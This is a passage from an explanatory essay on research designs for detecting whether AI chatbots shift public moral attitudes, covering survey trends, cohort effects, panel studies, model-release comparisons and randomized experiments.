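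Near the midpoint, a steady drift of 1.7 points a year would shift about 2 per cent of respondents a year. That is faster than the rise in acceptance of same-sex relations, which was 1.5 percentage points a year until 2022. Five annual Gallup polls would be enough to detect such a drift, but not to distinguish it from the kind of trend that was already under way before chatbots existed.

The recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relations does not show which way chatbots shift opinion. Even if they raised acceptance by half a percentage point a year, Gallup's figure could still have fallen by 9 percentage points in four years because of politics or anything else, only slightly less than it would have fallen without them. The fall also does not suggest that chatbots argue against same-sex relations. Gallup says approval of same-sex marriage, gay and lesbian relations and gender changes has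 slipped from peaks in the early 2020s, and chatbots are one of many things that changed in those years.

### Telling AI's influence from ordinary moral change

AI's influence would be hardest to recognise if it pushed attitudes the way they were already moving. Suppose that acceptance of assisted dying has risen by a percentage point a year for two decades and that chatbots lean towards accepting it. Because the number of users grows gradually, acceptance would start to rise slightly faster, with no sudden jump. Researchers could easily attribute the change to falling religious belief or new laws.

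The age pattern of a change in attitudes would not help much in identifying AI's influence. Moral averages change partly because younger generations replace older ones (a cohort effect) and partly because people of all ages change their minds around the same time (a period effect). In Downey's model, cohort effects account for most of the change in views on premarital sex, but there is a substantial period effect for same-sex relations. Gottfried and colleagues report that 57 per cent of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of older adults. AI's influence would therefore appear mainly among younger adults, and a survey analyst could easily mistake it for the arrival of a more liberal or more conservative generation.

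Comparing users with non-users at a single point in time would mislead for the same reason. Suppose half of adults are young and half old, 72 per cent of the young and 48 per cent of the old accept same-sex relations, and each group uses ChatGPT at the rate Gottfried and colleagues found. Users would then be 7 percentage points more accepting than non-users even if ChatGPT had never influenced anyone. Adjusting for age, religion and politics would shrink the gap, but people who take up chatbots may also differ in ways that surveys don't record, such as curiosity about new ideas.

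Following the same people over time works much better. If chatbot users, who make up half of adults, cause the national average to shift by 1.6 points, they shift by about 3.3 points compared with non-users. If people's answers correlate at 0.8 from one survey round to the next, a study would have a good chance of detecting that difference with only about 520 people who start using a chatbot and 520 who don't. Pew's survey drew on a standing panel, and about 21 per cent of its non-users said they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If they all did, that would be roughly 550 people. With a net direction of 0.2, however, the study would need about 13,000 people in each group.

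People still choose when to start using chatbots, so a later change in their views may have another cause. Someone who starts using ChatGPT when she enters university, for example, may become more liberal because of her new friends. Researchers could test for this by checking whether users' views were already shifting before they started, and by asking about moral questions on which the popular models take no side. A shift on those questions would suggest a cause other than the chatbot.

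Ordinary opinion polls are too small for such comparisons. Gallup found that acceptance of divorce fell by 14 percentage points among independents and rose by 12 among Republicans between 2025 and 2026. Each group probably had only about 250 people, so sampling error could account for much of both changes.

The release dates of new models could provide a different kind of evidence. When a company replaces a popular model, millions of users may get different advice on the same question within days, for reasons unrelated to public opinion. If the new model tends to answer differently on euthanasia but not on divorce, its users' opinions on euthanasia should begin to shift within weeks, while their opinions on divorce should not. Detecting this would require weekly or monthly surveys, because Gallup's interviews every May would miss a shift that began in June and had mostly faded by winter.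 Researchers would also need to record each version's answers before the company withdraws it.

AI's influence would be easier to spot on questions where opinion has hardly moved for decades. In Britain, 2 per cent of people in 1981 thought it justifiable to avoid a fare on public transport, and almost the same share did in 2022. If that figure began to rise after a popular chatbot started excusing fare-dodging, there would be no earlier trend to confuse with the chatbot's influence. But few people are close to changing sides on such a question, so researchers should look at the average rating on the ten-point scale instead of the share who call the act justifiable.

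Only an experiment can remove the remaining doubt about who chooses to use AI. Researchers could pay a random half of regular users to stop for several months, then compare their moral answers with those of the people who carried on. Any gap that opened would show how much influence continued use maintains. But if part of each earlier effect is permanent, the people who stopped would keep it, and the comparison would miss the part that matters most over the long run. They would also go on talking to friends who still use chatbots, so AI could still influence them indirectly.

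An AI company could run a more powerful test by giving random groups of users versions of its chatbot that lean different ways on one moral question. This would measure influence in everyday use, without paying participants and for as many months as the company wanted. It would also mean deliberately changing people's moral views, so the company should include only users who have agreed to take part. Existing conversation records cannot replace this test because, as Anthropic's researchers note, one cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would otherwise have asked.
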